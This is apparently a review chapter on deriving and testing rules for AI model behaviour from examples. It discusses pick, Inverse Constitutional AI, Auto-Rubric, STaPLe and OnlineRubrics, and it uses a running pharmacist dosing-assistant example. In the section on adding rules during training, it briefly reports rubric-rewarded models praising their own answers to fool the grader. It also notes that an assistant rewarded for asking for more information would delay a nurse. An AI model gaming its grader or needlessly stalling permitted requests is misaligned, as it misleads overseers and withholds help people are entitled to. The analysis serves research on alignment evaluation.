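*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes pick, a tool that relies on a person's answers to choose between candidate patterns. Pick starts from a description such as "Unix filepaths" and has a language model generate roughly four candidates. It then shows the user two strings at a time, chosen because the candidates disagree about them. The user accepts or rejects each string or marks it "unsure", and every verdict counts for or against each candidate. In the paper's example, four verdicts reduce four candidates to one. Because the user never has to state the rule, the method might also suit concepts that are hard to put into words.

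Pick eliminates a candidate after two verdicts against it. In early trials one verdict was enough, and many participants eliminated every candidate, including the right one. Raising the threshold to two reduced the share of participants who eliminated every candidate by an average of 27%.

The researchers compared people who chose directly from a list of candidates with people who judged cases, with or without seeing the list. Each group had 50 participants, and the table gives the percentage in each who reached the right result.

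| Task | Chose from the list | Judged cases, list visible | Judged cases, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| 24-hour times | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Calendar dates | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Access to accounts | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Access to grades | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Access to servers | 46 | 60 | 64 |

Several of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but judging cases never did worse. The dates task is the most relevant to growing a specification because none of its candidates was correct, so the right result was to reject them all. People who chose from the list usually accepted one anyway. Even with pick, 16% to 42% of participants got each task wrong.

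The same approach works for the three dosing rules. Each of these new questions separates one rule from the other two:

| New question | Child rule | Parent rule | Wording rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse asks for the usual dose of an antibiotic for a child and gives no weight | ask | answer | answer |
| A parent asks for the usual dose of a cough syrup for a child and gives no weight | ask | ask | answer |
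| An adult asks how much of a painkiller to take | answer | answer | ask |

If the pharmacist says that the assistant should ask the nurse for the weight, the parent rule and the wording rule are both eliminated. If she says it should answer, only the child rule is eliminated, and the cough syrup question can decide between the other two. No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to eliminate two of the three rules. A careful developer would also follow pick's example and ask her about a second, similar case, perhaps with a paramedic, before discarding a rule because of one verdict.

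Finding such a question is harder when the rules are in ordinary language. Pick works with formal languages, where a program can calculate which inputs one candidate accepts and another rejects. No program can do this for "parent" and "child", so a person or a model has to think of the nurse case. The executor also has to apply each rule as written. If it treats the nurse as a stand-in for the parent, the parent rule also gives "ask", and the pharmacist's verdict won't eliminate that rule.

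## How are rules extracted from examples?

The pharmacist can only choose between the child rule and the parent rule once someone has proposed them. Usually a language model proposes them, and most research on how it should do so starts from preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better one. A verified example becomes a preference pair when someone adds a response the assistant should not give. For the parent who leaves out the child's weight, the better response asks for the weight and the worse one gives a dose.

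### From many preferences to a short list

In Constitutional AI, a training method, a model judges responses by a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead starts from existing judgments and looks for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce them. It measures success by agreement, the percentage of response pairs for which the choice of a model given the principles matches the original label.

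A model looks at one pair of responses at a time and proposes several principles that could explain the label, such as "select the more polite output". A program then groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one at random from each group. The model applies each remaining principle to every pair and judges whether the principle favors the first response, favors the second, or isn't relevant. A filter drops principles that don't help reproduce the labels or are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of pairs they label correctly minus the number they label incorrectly, and keeps the top n.

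The testing and filtering steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues left them out, performance fell on every dataset they tried, and it was no better than guessing where the labels went against the model's own preferences.

Labels that match the model's preferences are a poor test of extraction, because the model can reproduce them without any principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed the labels in a set of human judgments. They extracted principles from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. With the original labels, GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as without them. With every label reversed, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the labels when it chose the response it judged better, and with 66% when it followed the extracted principles, so the principles must have carried information from the pairs. Using 324 pairs for extraction did not help further (61%, against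 34% without principles).

This experiment is encouraging for a company whose policy departs from common practice. But reversing every label is an unusually simple departure, because one principle, such as "select the less helpful response", would explain much of it. A real policy might agree with common practice on most questions and differ on a few, which would be harder to infer from 65 pairs. The principles also need a capable model to apply them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels when given the same lists of principles.

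A principle can fit the labels without being anyone's reason for them. On 5,115 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots, the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" response applied to 97% of the pairs and matched 57% of those labels, though few users can have wanted responses that were too long. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles only correlate with the labels and that several lists of principles may explain the same data equally well. For the dosing assistant, if the pharmacist writes all the good responses herself and copies the bad ones from a wordy chatbot, "prefer the shorter response" might fit all 40 pairs.

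### Testing a rule on its own pair

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that puts more work into each pair. A model called the extractor reads one pair with its label and writes rules that should explain the label. A model then judges the pair by those rules. If it picks the wrong response, the extractor receives a description of the failure and writes new rules, up to ten times. On pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset with human labels, the model picked the preferred response 86.1% of the time using the first set of rules and 95.8% of the time after nine revisions.

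Suppose there are two pairs of responses about dosing. In the first, a parent asks for a child's dose without giving the child's weight. The better response asks for the weight, and the worse one names a dose. The extractor first writes "prefer the more specific response". The judge applies this rule and picks the response that names a dose, so the rule fails. The extractor then writes "ask for the weight before giving a dose". With this rule the judge picks the better response, so the rule passes. In the second pair, a nurse asks for the usual adult dose of an antibiotic. The better response gives the dose, and the worse one asks for the patient's weight. The extractor writes "give the dose without asking questions", which passes on the first try.

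The table applies both rules to the other pair and to the whole seed set, along with the rule that the pharmacist intended.

| Rule | Parent's pair | Nurse's pair | Right in seed set | Wrong in seed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the weight before giving a dose | right | wrong | 16 | 24 |
| Give the dose without asking questions | wrong | right | 30 | 10 |
| Ask for the weight before giving a child's dose | right | doesn't apply | 16 | 0 |

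Both extracted rules pass on their own pair and fail on the other. A single pair can't show where a rule should stop applying, because it contains only one situation. Revising the rule until it passes doesn't help, because the revision stops at the first rule that passes, however broad it is.

Inverse Constitutional AI tests each principle on all the pairs, while Auto-Rubric's loop tests a rule only on the pair it came from. Testing on all the pairs would eliminate the rule "ask for the weight before giving a dose", which is wrong more often than it is right. Xie and colleagues nevertheless criticize Inverse Constitutional AI for often lacking verification.

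The wider test can still rank the wrong rule first. If rules are scored by right votes minus wrong votes, "give the dose without asking questions" gets 20 and the intended rule gets 16. A company that kept only the top rule would keep the one that is wrong for all ten parents who left out the weight. Ranking by precision would put the intended rule first, but it would also favor rules that apply to only one or two cases and get them right.

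Another weakness of a pass-or-fail test is that the judge may pick the right response without relying on the principle. To account for this, Kostolansky and Manyika, in *Iterative Interactive Inverse Constitutional AI*, calculate how much more likely a model is to produce the preferred response than the rejected one, first without a principle and then with it. The difference is the principle's utility. A principle that repeats what the model already prefers should therefore score close to zero. They report that the search for new principles can overfit them to particular prompts and responses because it still works on one pair at a time.

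### Compressing the pool

Auto-Rubric produces a pool of overlapping rules, which it reduces to a smaller set. It converts each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a direction in space, so that rules with similar meanings point in similar directions. It then looks for a set R of rules whose directions are as different as possible, as measured by the coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

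Each column of the table E is one rule's embedding, so EᵀE lists how similar each pair of rules is. |R| is the number of rules, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The determinant, det, grows with the volume the rules' directions span. Two unrelated rules span a larger area than two copies of the same rule, which lie on one line and span none.

For an invented example, suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that unrelated rules point at right angles to each other.

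| Set of rules | Coding rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One rule | 0.80 | |
| Two unrelated rules | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| Three unrelated rules | 1.27 | +0.17 |
| Two unrelated rules and a copy of one of them | 1.07 | −0.03 |

The changes in the last two rows are relative to two unrelated rules. The copy lowers the coding rate because it increases |R| without adding a new direction.

A greedy algorithm builds the rule set by repeatedly adding the rule that raises the coding rate most, until the gain is too small. Xie and colleagues processed ten pairs at a time, combining the new rules with the existing set. The gain turned negative at the sixth batch, and the process stopped after the seventh, having used 70 pairs. A model then sorted the roughly 60 remaining rules under five headings, each with a few concrete checks.

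This early stop shows that new rules had begun to resemble old ones. Xie and colleagues take it as a sign that the remaining data essentially repeats the same principles. But the formula doesn't include the labels, so the stop would also occur if the extractor kept writing the same general advice regardless of the labels.

The coding rate also doesn't measure whether a small difference in wording matters. "Ask for the weight before giving a dose" and "ask for the weight before giving a child's dose" differ by one word, so their embeddings would probably be close. Suppose the second rule is the intended one and their similarity is 0.9, where 1 means identical. If the broad rule is already in the set with three unrelated rules, adding the intended rule lowers the coding rate by 0.004, so the algorithm leaves it out. If the intended rule had entered first, the algorithm would have left out the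 broad one. Which rule enters first depends on its similarity to the others, regardless of which one is right. Inverse Constitutional AI could also lose the intended rule, because it keeps one rule from each group at random before testing any of them.

### Coverage, precision and contribution

Xie and colleagues evaluate the finished rules with three measures on held-out pairs. Coverage is again the share of pairs to which a rule applies, which here means the rule, used alone, favors one response instead of declaring a tie. Precision is the share of those pairs that the rule gets right. Contribution is the accuracy of the full rule set minus its accuracy without that rule.

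They applied the measures to the five headings instead of the individual rules.

| Heading | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 91.9 | 62.8 | 4.4 |
| Compliance with requirements | 85.9 | 59.2 | 3.7 |
| Clarity and structure | 97.9 | 65.1 | 7.1 |
| Comprehensive coverage | 97.2 | 65.9 | 4.8 |
| Fidelity to narrative and context | 71.9 | 68.2 | 3.7 |

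No heading is reliable alone, since random choice would be right about half the time. But removing any one lowers accuracy, so they seem to complement each other.

Contribution can be misleading when two rules overlap. Suppose the dosing specification contains both the child rule and the parent rule. In all ten seed cases where the weight is missing, a parent is asking, so the assistant still gets them right if either rule is removed, and both rules have a contribution of zero. A developer who deleted every rule with no contribution would remove both, and the assistant would get those ten cases wrong. Deleting one rule at a time and recalculating would avoid this, but the developer would have no reason, based on the seed set, to keep the child rule instead of the parent rule.

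### How much came from the 70 pairs?

Xie and colleagues conclude that alignment signals are "highly compressible", based mainly on results from RewardBench2, a benchmark that tests whether a judge prefers the right response. The small language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% using rules from 70 pairs. They compared it with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model of the same size, which gives each response a numerical score without explaining it. The reward model scored 78.20% after training on 26 million pairs.

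The other results that Xie and colleagues report put this comparison in context. The last column averages RewardBench2 with three similar benchmarks.

| Judge | RewardBench2 (%) | Four-benchmark average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without rules | 74.37 | 81.84 |
| Qwen3-8B with a hand-written prompt | 78.93 | 82.25 |
| Qwen3-8B with Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.73 | 84.45 |
| Qwen3-8B with Auto-Rubric | 80.91 | 84.60 |
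| Skywork reward model | 78.20 | 81.98 |

Qwen3-8B scored 74.37% without any rules. The rules added 6.54 points, removing about a quarter of its errors. This is a useful improvement, but most of the score comes from what the model already knew. The hand-written prompt, adapted from the Arena-Hard benchmark, achieved more than two-thirds of the gain on RewardBench2 without any preference pairs, enough to beat the reward model there. It did much worse on some other benchmarks, so learned rules seem safer across different tasks. On average, however, Auto-Rubric was only 0.15 points better than Inverse Constitutional AI.

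With the larger Qwen3-32B as judge, the hand-written prompt (83.22%) and Inverse Constitutional AI (82.57%) scored higher than Auto-Rubric (82.27%) on RewardBench2. Auto-Rubric had the highest average across benchmarks of the three, mostly because of its score on one other benchmark.

Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, scored 43.80% on RewardBench2 without rules and 45.36% with rules from the same dataset. If the rules contained most of what a good judge needs, they should have helped this model far more. Their usefulness depends on the judge's existing ability to interpret and apply them. The page of rules that Xie and colleagues extracted covers only the small part of good judging that Qwen3 didn't already apply by default.

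The rules themselves support this interpretation. They require the judge to check facts, follow instructions and write clearly, and a developer could have written them without looking at any pairs. Rules learned from labels that GPT-4 had produced worked almost as well (80.54%) as rules learned from human labels. Xie and colleagues see this as evidence that the method is robust, but we would also expect it if the labels had little influence on the rules.

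The comparison with trained reward models is selective too. Another Skywork model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 86.50% on RewardBench2 and averaged 90.93% across the four benchmarks, a higher average than any rule-guided judge in the paper, including much larger ones.

To see which steps helped, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time, using Qwen3-32B as the judge.

| Version | RewardBench2 (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
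|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.27 | 88.11 |
| Rules written once, without revision | 79.84 | 86.07 |
| Rules revised without checking the label | 81.98 | 85.79 |
| Random selection instead of the coding rate | 79.11 | 86.80 |
| Plain list instead of headings | 81.14 | 87.41 |

Choosing a varied set of rules clearly helped, since random selection lowered the RewardBench2 score by 3.16 points. The evidence for checking each rule against its label is mixed. Revising without the check lowered the score by only 0.29 points on RewardBench2, which is less than the usual variation between runs, but by 2.32 points on RM-Bench, another benchmark for judges.

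A few dozen pairs may therefore be enough to bring out the ordinary standards for a good response that a capable model has already learned. These benchmarks don't test whether that many pairs could teach it an unusual dosing policy. Xie and colleagues caution that rules from general conversations may miss the nuances of specialized domains.

### Comparing the responses before writing rules

One way to get more information from the pairs is to have the model describe how the responses differ before it writes any rules. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) first have a model assess each response on relevant dimensions, such as logic or safety, and quote the parts of the prompt and response that support each assessment. A model then turns the differences into a short set of rules. Liu and colleagues keep the set only if a judge that follows it picks the preferred response, so this test,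 too, covers only the pair the rules came from. They used 3,000 pairs to train a smaller model to write such rules.

In one example, a user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One response is a single complete sentence, and the other is a long formatted report that breaks off in the middle. A judge without rules praised the report for its detail and missed the broken ending. The rule writer wrote a rule that the summary must not stop mid-sentence, and the judge then correctly chose the one-sentence response.

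Across three benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.4% without rules, 79.0% with rules written in one step, and 85.8% with rules based on the quoted differences. Liu and colleagues explain that rules written in one step often come from the model's general assumptions and don't suit the responses in question.

How much rules help depends on how well the judge does without them. On RM-Bench, one judge scored 74.7% without rules and 86.1% with them. Xie and colleagues reported 86.9% for Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark without any rules, probably because they let it reason at length before answering. Good rules and longer reasoning may partly correct the same mistakes, in which case using both would help less than the sum of their separate gains.

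The trained model also serves a different purpose. It writes new rules for each prompt after reading both responses, so the rules never form a single document that someone could review. To produce a specification, a developer would have to merge thousands of these rules, which could make them too broad.

Longer lists of rules aren't necessarily more informative. Liu and colleagues found that most pairs in an existing dataset of model-written rules had at least seven rules. Deleting a few rules at random and retraining a reward model changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 points.

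### Rules without a verified seed

All the methods so far start from labelled pairs. In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025) instead have a model find principles that improve its own responses. Their method, STaPLe, uses expectation-maximization, a standard technique for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. The technique alternates between using the current model to guess the hidden part and refitting the model to those guesses. In STaPLe, the hidden part is the principle that would turn the model's first response into a better one.

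In the guessing step, the model answers a prompt and then sees a reference response from a public dataset. It proposes several principles that might bring its answer closer to the reference, and writes a revised answer for each. The program measures how similar each revision is to the reference and keeps the one that improves most on the first answer, if any does. In the refitting step, the model trains on the sequence of prompt, first answer, principle and revised answer. It can then propose a principle and revise its answer without seeing a reference.

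Ramji and colleagues used 50,000 prompts in the first iteration and 10,000 new ones in each later iteration. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred each model's responses to those of a fixed comparison model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions.

| Model | At the start (%) | After four iterations, trained on revised answers only (%) | After four iterations of STaPLe (%) |
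|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4 | 37.8 | 40.2 |

The revised answers alone accounted for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of each improvement, and training the models to state the principle added between 1.6 and 2.8 points. The average improvement across the three models fell from 9.2 points after the third iteration to about 8.2 after the fourth. Qwen was still improving, but the other two had levelled off or slipped.

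The process yields thousands of principles. In one version, Ramji and colleagues group similar principles after each guessing step and replace every principle with the most central member of its group. This version did about as well on the benchmarks as the one without grouping. By the fourth iteration, its list was at most half as long as in the first, and a smaller share of the principles were new.

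Ramji and colleagues interpret the shorter list as a sign that the model is converging on a stable set of principles. That may be true, but a model trained on its own principles will naturally propose them again, so stability doesn't show whether the principles are right. In the country example, the scores also settled into a stable pattern, with Emma ranked far above France.

The reference responses provide some outside control, but only over the answers. The program accepts a principle because it made the answer match the reference better, which the main experiments measured by shared word sequences. An answer that repeated the reference's phrasing but gave the wrong dose could score higher than correct advice in different words. No verified example shows when a principle should apply, and no person has to approve the principle. Ramji and colleagues recommend that people review the principles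 after each guessing step to catch harmful ones.

### Adding rules during training

Rules that fit the original examples can become inadequate as training changes the model's behavior. Earlier researchers found, for instance, that models rewarded according to rubrics began to praise their own answers, with phrases such as "the following advice is the most relevant". This often fooled the grading model, and no one had thought to write a rule against it.

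*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes OnlineRubrics, a method that adds rules during training. It starts with a human-written rubric of weighted rules for each prompt. A grader decides which rules a response satisfies, and the reward is the total weight of those rules divided by the highest possible score. At each training step, another model compares eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turns the differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new weighted rules. After removing duplicates, the program adds about eight rules to that prompt's rubric and uses them in calculating the reward.

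These pairs have no labels, unlike those in Auto-Rubric, so the model that writes the rules also decides which differences are improvements. The algorithm doesn't test the new rules against any human judgment before it uses them.

The results were nevertheless good. Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 general prompts with about ten human-written rules each. The first results column below shows how well responses to held-out prompts satisfied human-written rules. The others give AlpacaEval win rates before and after correcting for response length.

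| Training | Human-written rules (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | AlpacaEval, corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rules only | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus rules from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus rules from comparisons with the previous model | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The first results column matters most for a specification because it measures how well the model satisfies the human-written rules. With the added rules, the model did slightly better on this measure than when it trained on human-written rules alone. Comparing two responses gave better results than looking at one, though by only 0.3 points on this measure. The large gain on AlpacaEval shrinks to 2.4 points after correcting for response length, so longer responses probably account for much of it.

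Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding rules. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of rules, some of which are missing from the rubric. The error in each training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing rules, so adding those rules lowers that limit. The argument assumes every added rule belongs to the true set. A wrong rule leaves the missing weight unchanged and adds its own weight to the possible error. If the dosing assistant's rubric gained the rule "asks for more information before giving any dose", each update would reward the assistant for delaying the nurse.

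## How are new cases written and judged?

No extraction method can recover a distinction that the cases don't contain. The dosing seed set can't separate the child rule from the parent rule, for example, until someone adds a question from a babysitter or a nurse. Writing such questions by hand is slow, so developers usually have a language model write them, but someone still has to decide the right response to each one.

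### When the model also writes the answers

*Self-Instruct* (2022) left that decision to the model too. It was designed to produce training data rather than a specification, but later methods have reused its procedure and seed tasks. It began with 175 human-written tasks, 25 of them classification tasks. At each step, a program showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and asked for new ones. The model then wrote example inputs and answers for each new task. The pool grew to about 52,000 tasks. *REFINE-AF* (2025), a similar method, starts from the same 175 tasks.

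A program added a new task to the pool only if its wording scored below 0.7 for similarity to every task already there. The score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, relative to their lengths. The program also dropped tasks that mentioned images or graphs, which a text model couldn't handle, and examples that gave different answers to the same input.

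None of these filters tests whether an answer is right. In a sample of 200 generated tasks, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct. *Self-Instruct* argues that flawed examples can still help in training, because most of them have the right format or are partly correct. That may be true for teaching a model to follow instructions in general, but in a specification each case can become evidence for a rule. If two in five new answers were wrong, the errors would soon outnumber a seed set of 40 cases.

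The overlap filter would also remove useful cases from a specification. "How much cough syrup can I give my daughter?" and "How much cough syrup can I give my daughter, who weighs 20 kilos?" have a ROUGE-L score of 0.82, so the program would discard whichever came second. But the assistant should respond to them differently, and together they show exactly where the child rule stops applying.

*Self-Instruct* reports that more varied seeds lead to more varied and better tasks. Narrow seeds are a concern for the dosing assistant, because a model that has only seen parents ask about children will probably write more questions from parents.

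### A case repository in four steps

Feng and colleagues use the model more narrowly, only to write variations on starting questions. People choose those questions, decide which details matter and judge the results.

They begin by collecting seed questions. For legal advice, many of the 33 came from users of a Reddit forum.

Next, experts identify the details that matter. The team held six online workshops in August 2023, each with three or four of the 20 experts, mostly practising lawyers from the United States and Britain. The experts saw the seed questions with five types of response: a warning about the content policy, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cites facts, and a follow-up question. They judged a type appropriate if they had no concerns about the asker receiving it, then discussed which details had affected their choices. For the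 mobile game company, these "key dimensions" included where the company operates, whether its advertisers collect data, whether minors play, what kind of data it collects and how its terms of service are worded.

In the third step, GPT-4 receives a seed question, one dimension and a number n, and writes n versions that differ along that dimension. A larger n produces finer differences.

Finally, crowd workers rate each of the five responses on appropriateness, likely harm to themselves, and likely harm to others who ask the same question. They can also edit a case to remove nonsense. Some cases make weak precedents even after editing, because they lack a key detail or because people don't much care about the outcome.

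The published results are preliminary. Feng and colleagues give examples of the experts' dimensions and the model's variations, but no ratings from the public. In an earlier version of their paper, they called the rating step "proposed" and were still looking for a way to tell when they had enough judgments. If each of the 33 questions had five dimensions and three versions along each, there would be 495 new cases, and a single set of ratings for all of them would take 7,425 answers.

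In the original sample case, the owner of the game company asks broadly what the legal strategy should be. The model was supposed to change only what the advertisers do with user data, but all three of its variations also narrow the question to privacy, advertising rules and consent. If raters preferred a more specific answer for a variation than for the original, we couldn't tell whether the advertisers' behavior or the narrower question made the difference. Comparing the three variations with each other would be safer.

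For the dosing assistant, public ratings would not be enough to turn a case into a verified example, because most people can't tell whether a dose is safe. Public ratings could still help with other questions, such as whether a refusal sounds insulting.

### Keeping precedents beside rules

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI alignment with the way judges reason, and argues that cases are worth keeping after someone has extracted rules from them because rules and precedents depend on each other. One of its examples is the rule "no vehicles in the park", a standard one in legal philosophy. The text of the rule doesn't settle whether a bicycle is a vehicle, so its meaning depends partly on past rulings. But a ruling contains many facts, and it takes a rule to show which of them mattered.

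A model given only a principle, such as "be just", has to rely on what its training data suggests "just" means, so developers can't easily predict how it will apply the principle to a new situation. A set of decisions about particular situations narrows the meaning, and the developers know which decisions are in the set.

Precedents also let people agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reason, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Suppose two pharmacists agree that the assistant should ask a babysitter for the child's weight. One thinks so because the dose depends on it, and the other because the babysitter will then have to call the parents. They can record the case as a shared precedent, but they may disagree about the next case, in which the babysitter already knows the weight.

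The main difficulty is deciding which similarities count. Caputo cites Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and different in infinitely many ways. The nurse who leaves out a child's weight, for example, resembles both the nurse in one precedent, who should get an answer, and the parent in the other, who should be asked a question. Nothing in the two precedents shows which resemblance matters more.

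Varying one detail at a time helps only with details that someone has already thought of. Caputo objects that Feng and colleagues let experts choose those details, which leaves out whatever other people consider important. A model could in principle work out the relevant details from a large enough set of judgments, but collecting that many would defeat the purpose of teaching by example. Caputo would instead have the public choose principles, such as fairness, and have a model write situations that test them. People would then judge each situation and explain their verdicts. This seems reasonable for fairness, but for dosing it would exclude the experts who know that kidney disease matters.

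When Caputo wrote the article, little direct evidence supported the claim that precedents make a model more predictable. Feng's team, which Caputo has since begun working with, had not yet used its cases to train a language model.

### Data-prompt co-evolution

Lee and Kahng call their approach data-prompt co-evolution because the test cases and the instructions develop together. Every revision starts from a failure that a person has seen. The approach responds to a problem that came up in their interviews. One developer's team could get human review only about once a month and relied on gut feeling in between.

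Their running example is a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions. One cycle has six steps:

1. Find a failure. A model reads the current instructions and writes questions for which they are likely to be ambiguous. One user asks how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs. The chatbot refuses because the question is about employment, and the developer marks the response as incorrect.
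2. State the reason. The system suggests two reasons, and the developer picks one or writes another. Here the reason is that the chatbot should answer questions about credit scores even when they come up in connection with a job.
3. Generate neighbours. A model writes three new questions that keep the trigger named in the reason (a question about credit scores) and the style of the original, but change the context. The prompt tells the model not to widen the scope.
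4. Label them. If the chatbot gets all three wrong, the reason seems to apply generally. If not, the developer can make it more specific.
5. Revise the instructions. The system suggests a new line based on the failure, the reason and the labels, which the developer can accept, edit or replace.
6. Retest on everything. The new cases join the test set, and the system shows the responses under the old and new instructions side by side, with a model's provisional verdicts.

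The retest takes little computing time. The model that gives the verdicts took 3.4 seconds for 50 cases, with 20 requests running in parallel. Reading the results takes much longer, and one participant asked for a way to hide cases whose responses hadn't changed.

Lee and Kahng tested the first step with four simulated policies for moderating comments. About 64% of the comments their system wrote exposed a failure under the policy in use, compared with 50% for a prompt that simply asked for inputs that would make the model fail and 3% for a prompt that asked for typical inputs. Developers who rely on typical cases may therefore take a long time to find a problem.

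They also report that 92% of their system's comments exposed a failure under at least one of the four policies, compared with 68% for the prompt that asked for failures. They take this to mean that the comments fall in gray areas where reasonable policies disagree. But the measure also counts comments that the model got wrong under all four policies, which would not be gray areas.

The neighbours in the third step all keep the trigger, so they can show that a reason holds in other contexts, but not where it stops applying. Revised instructions that let the chatbot answer any question about jobs or housing could pass on all three neighbours. Only an older case about something off-topic, such as how to write a job application, would reveal the mistake.

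### The study with 16 participants

The 16 students had up to ten minutes each with the full system and the plain editor. The two tasks were moderating a student forum and moderating restaurant reviews, and the researchers balanced the order and the pairing of tasks with tools. Participants always started with three test cases. With the plain editor, they could save versions and run tests, but they received no suggestions and had to come up with any further cases themselves.

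The labels behind the F1 scores covered 20 real comments per task, eight of which the researchers had chosen because they were borderline.

| Measure | Full system | Plain editor |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases per participant | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Saved versions of the instructions | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Words in the final instructions | 111 | 81 |
| Participants who stated an exception or limit | 13 | 9 |
| Participants who included a concrete example | 9 | 2 |
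| Share of test cases that exposed a failure | 52% | 27% |
| Average F1 score | 0.69 | 0.56 |

If the two tools were equally good, a difference in F1 at least this large would occur by chance only about 2.4% of the time. The difference is small in practice, with the average gain equivalent to correctly flagging roughly one more comment per person. For example, suppose a participant objects to 6 of the 20 comments, and the model flags 5 comments, 3 of them correctly. The F1 score is 0.55. If the model also flags one more of the six, the score rises to 0.67.

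The plain editor lacked several features at once, so we can't tell whether the generated cases, the stated reasons, the neighbours or the suggested revisions made the difference. Participants also labelled the 20 comments after using each tool, by which time their standards may have shifted. If the system's suggestions had moved a participant closer to the model's view of borderline comments, the F1 score would have risen even without better instructions.

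A study of this size can give reasonable evidence that a short guided session helps people like these students write instructions that match their own verdicts. It can't show how well the instructions would match after months of additions, or when several people with different standards share a test set. Participants reported some problems that would probably matter more over time. One found the generated examples too similar to each other, and another struggled to label ambiguous cases with only "correct" and "incorrect" to choose from.

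### A neighbourhood of dosing cases

Suppose the dosing specification contains the parent rule. A model writes a question from a babysitter who wants to know how much fever syrup to give a four-year-old. The assistant names a dose without asking for the child's weight, and the pharmacist marks this incorrect. The system suggests two reasons, "a babysitter needs the parents' permission" and "the dose depends on the child's weight, whoever is asking". The pharmacist picks the second, so the trigger is a request for a child's dose that doesn't give the child's weight.

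The first three questions below keep the trigger, as in Lee and Kahng's method. The last three each remove part of it to test where the rule stops applying. The middle column shows the labels a careless model might give if it wrote the answers as well as the questions.

| New question | Careless model's label | Pharmacist's label |
|---|---|---|
| A grandfather asks for his grandson's dose and gives no weight | ask | ask |
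| A school nurse asks for a pupil's dose and gives no weight | ask | ask |
| A mother says she weighs 60 kilos and takes two tablets, and asks how many her son can have | answer | ask |
| A babysitter asks for a child's dose and gives the child's weight | answer | answer |
| A babysitter asks for her own dose | answer | answer |
| A babysitter asks whether a child's syrup has to go in the fridge | answer | answer |

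The mother's question gives her own weight, not the child's. If nobody corrects the label, the rule "ask for the weight before giving a child's dose, unless the message contains a weight" agrees with all six labels. The intended rule agrees with only five, so the wrong label makes the worse rule look better.

Retesting on the seed set wouldn't reveal this. If no parent in the 40 seed cases mentions their own weight, both rules match every case. The assistant could then pass every test and still calculate a child's dose from an adult's weight.

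The pharmacist corrects the label and revises the rule to "if the patient is a child and the message doesn't give the child's own weight, ask for it, whoever is asking". The retest now covers 47 cases: the 40 seeds, the original failure and the six new questions. Only the mother's question distinguishes the revised rule from the one that accepts any weight, so the pharmacist should keep it even if she later trims the test set.

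### When the standard itself changes

The pharmacist's verdicts may change because of criteria drift, but all of this treats them as fixed. Shankar and colleagues add that some criteria seem to depend on the particular outputs a person has seen, which they consider a serious problem for any approach that assumes people can set their criteria independently of the outputs. Testing every new rule against judgments from the first week relies on that assumption, so it can reject a rule that corrects them.

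Reading transcripts convinced the pharmacist that nurses should state the patient's kidney function. If she makes this revision deliberately, she first changes the judgment on the seed case, and the rule must then change to match. Unnoticed drift occurs when the rule changes first and the old judgment either continues to contradict it or drops out of the test, without anyone having decided that the judgment was wrong.

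A useful record of the revision would include the old and new judgments, the date, her name, her reason and the transcripts that changed her mind. She should then check whether the same reason applies to the rest of the seed set. Suppose kidney function also matters for the drugs in three of the other 23 adult cases, and she revises those too. The loosened rule, "ask for more information before giving any dose", now matches 14 of the 40 seed cases instead of 10. It still fails on the other 26, so correcting the seed set hasn't made it acceptable.

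Courts revise precedents openly too. In 1969, the US Supreme Court replaced its "clear and present danger" test for restricting speech with a test of "imminent lawless action". Caputo points out that the old test remains informative, because later judges can learn something about the law from the need to replace it. For the same reason, the pharmacist should keep her original judgment on record instead of overwriting it. An extractor given both versions and her explanation is more likely to learn that the issue is kidney function, not nurses.

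When the pharmacist's standard changes, it doesn't necessarily improve. The transcripts she reads come from the assistant, and if it has been asking everyone for more information, asking for more may begin to seem normal to her. Before she records a revision, she could judge the nurse's question again on another day, without seeing the assistant's response.

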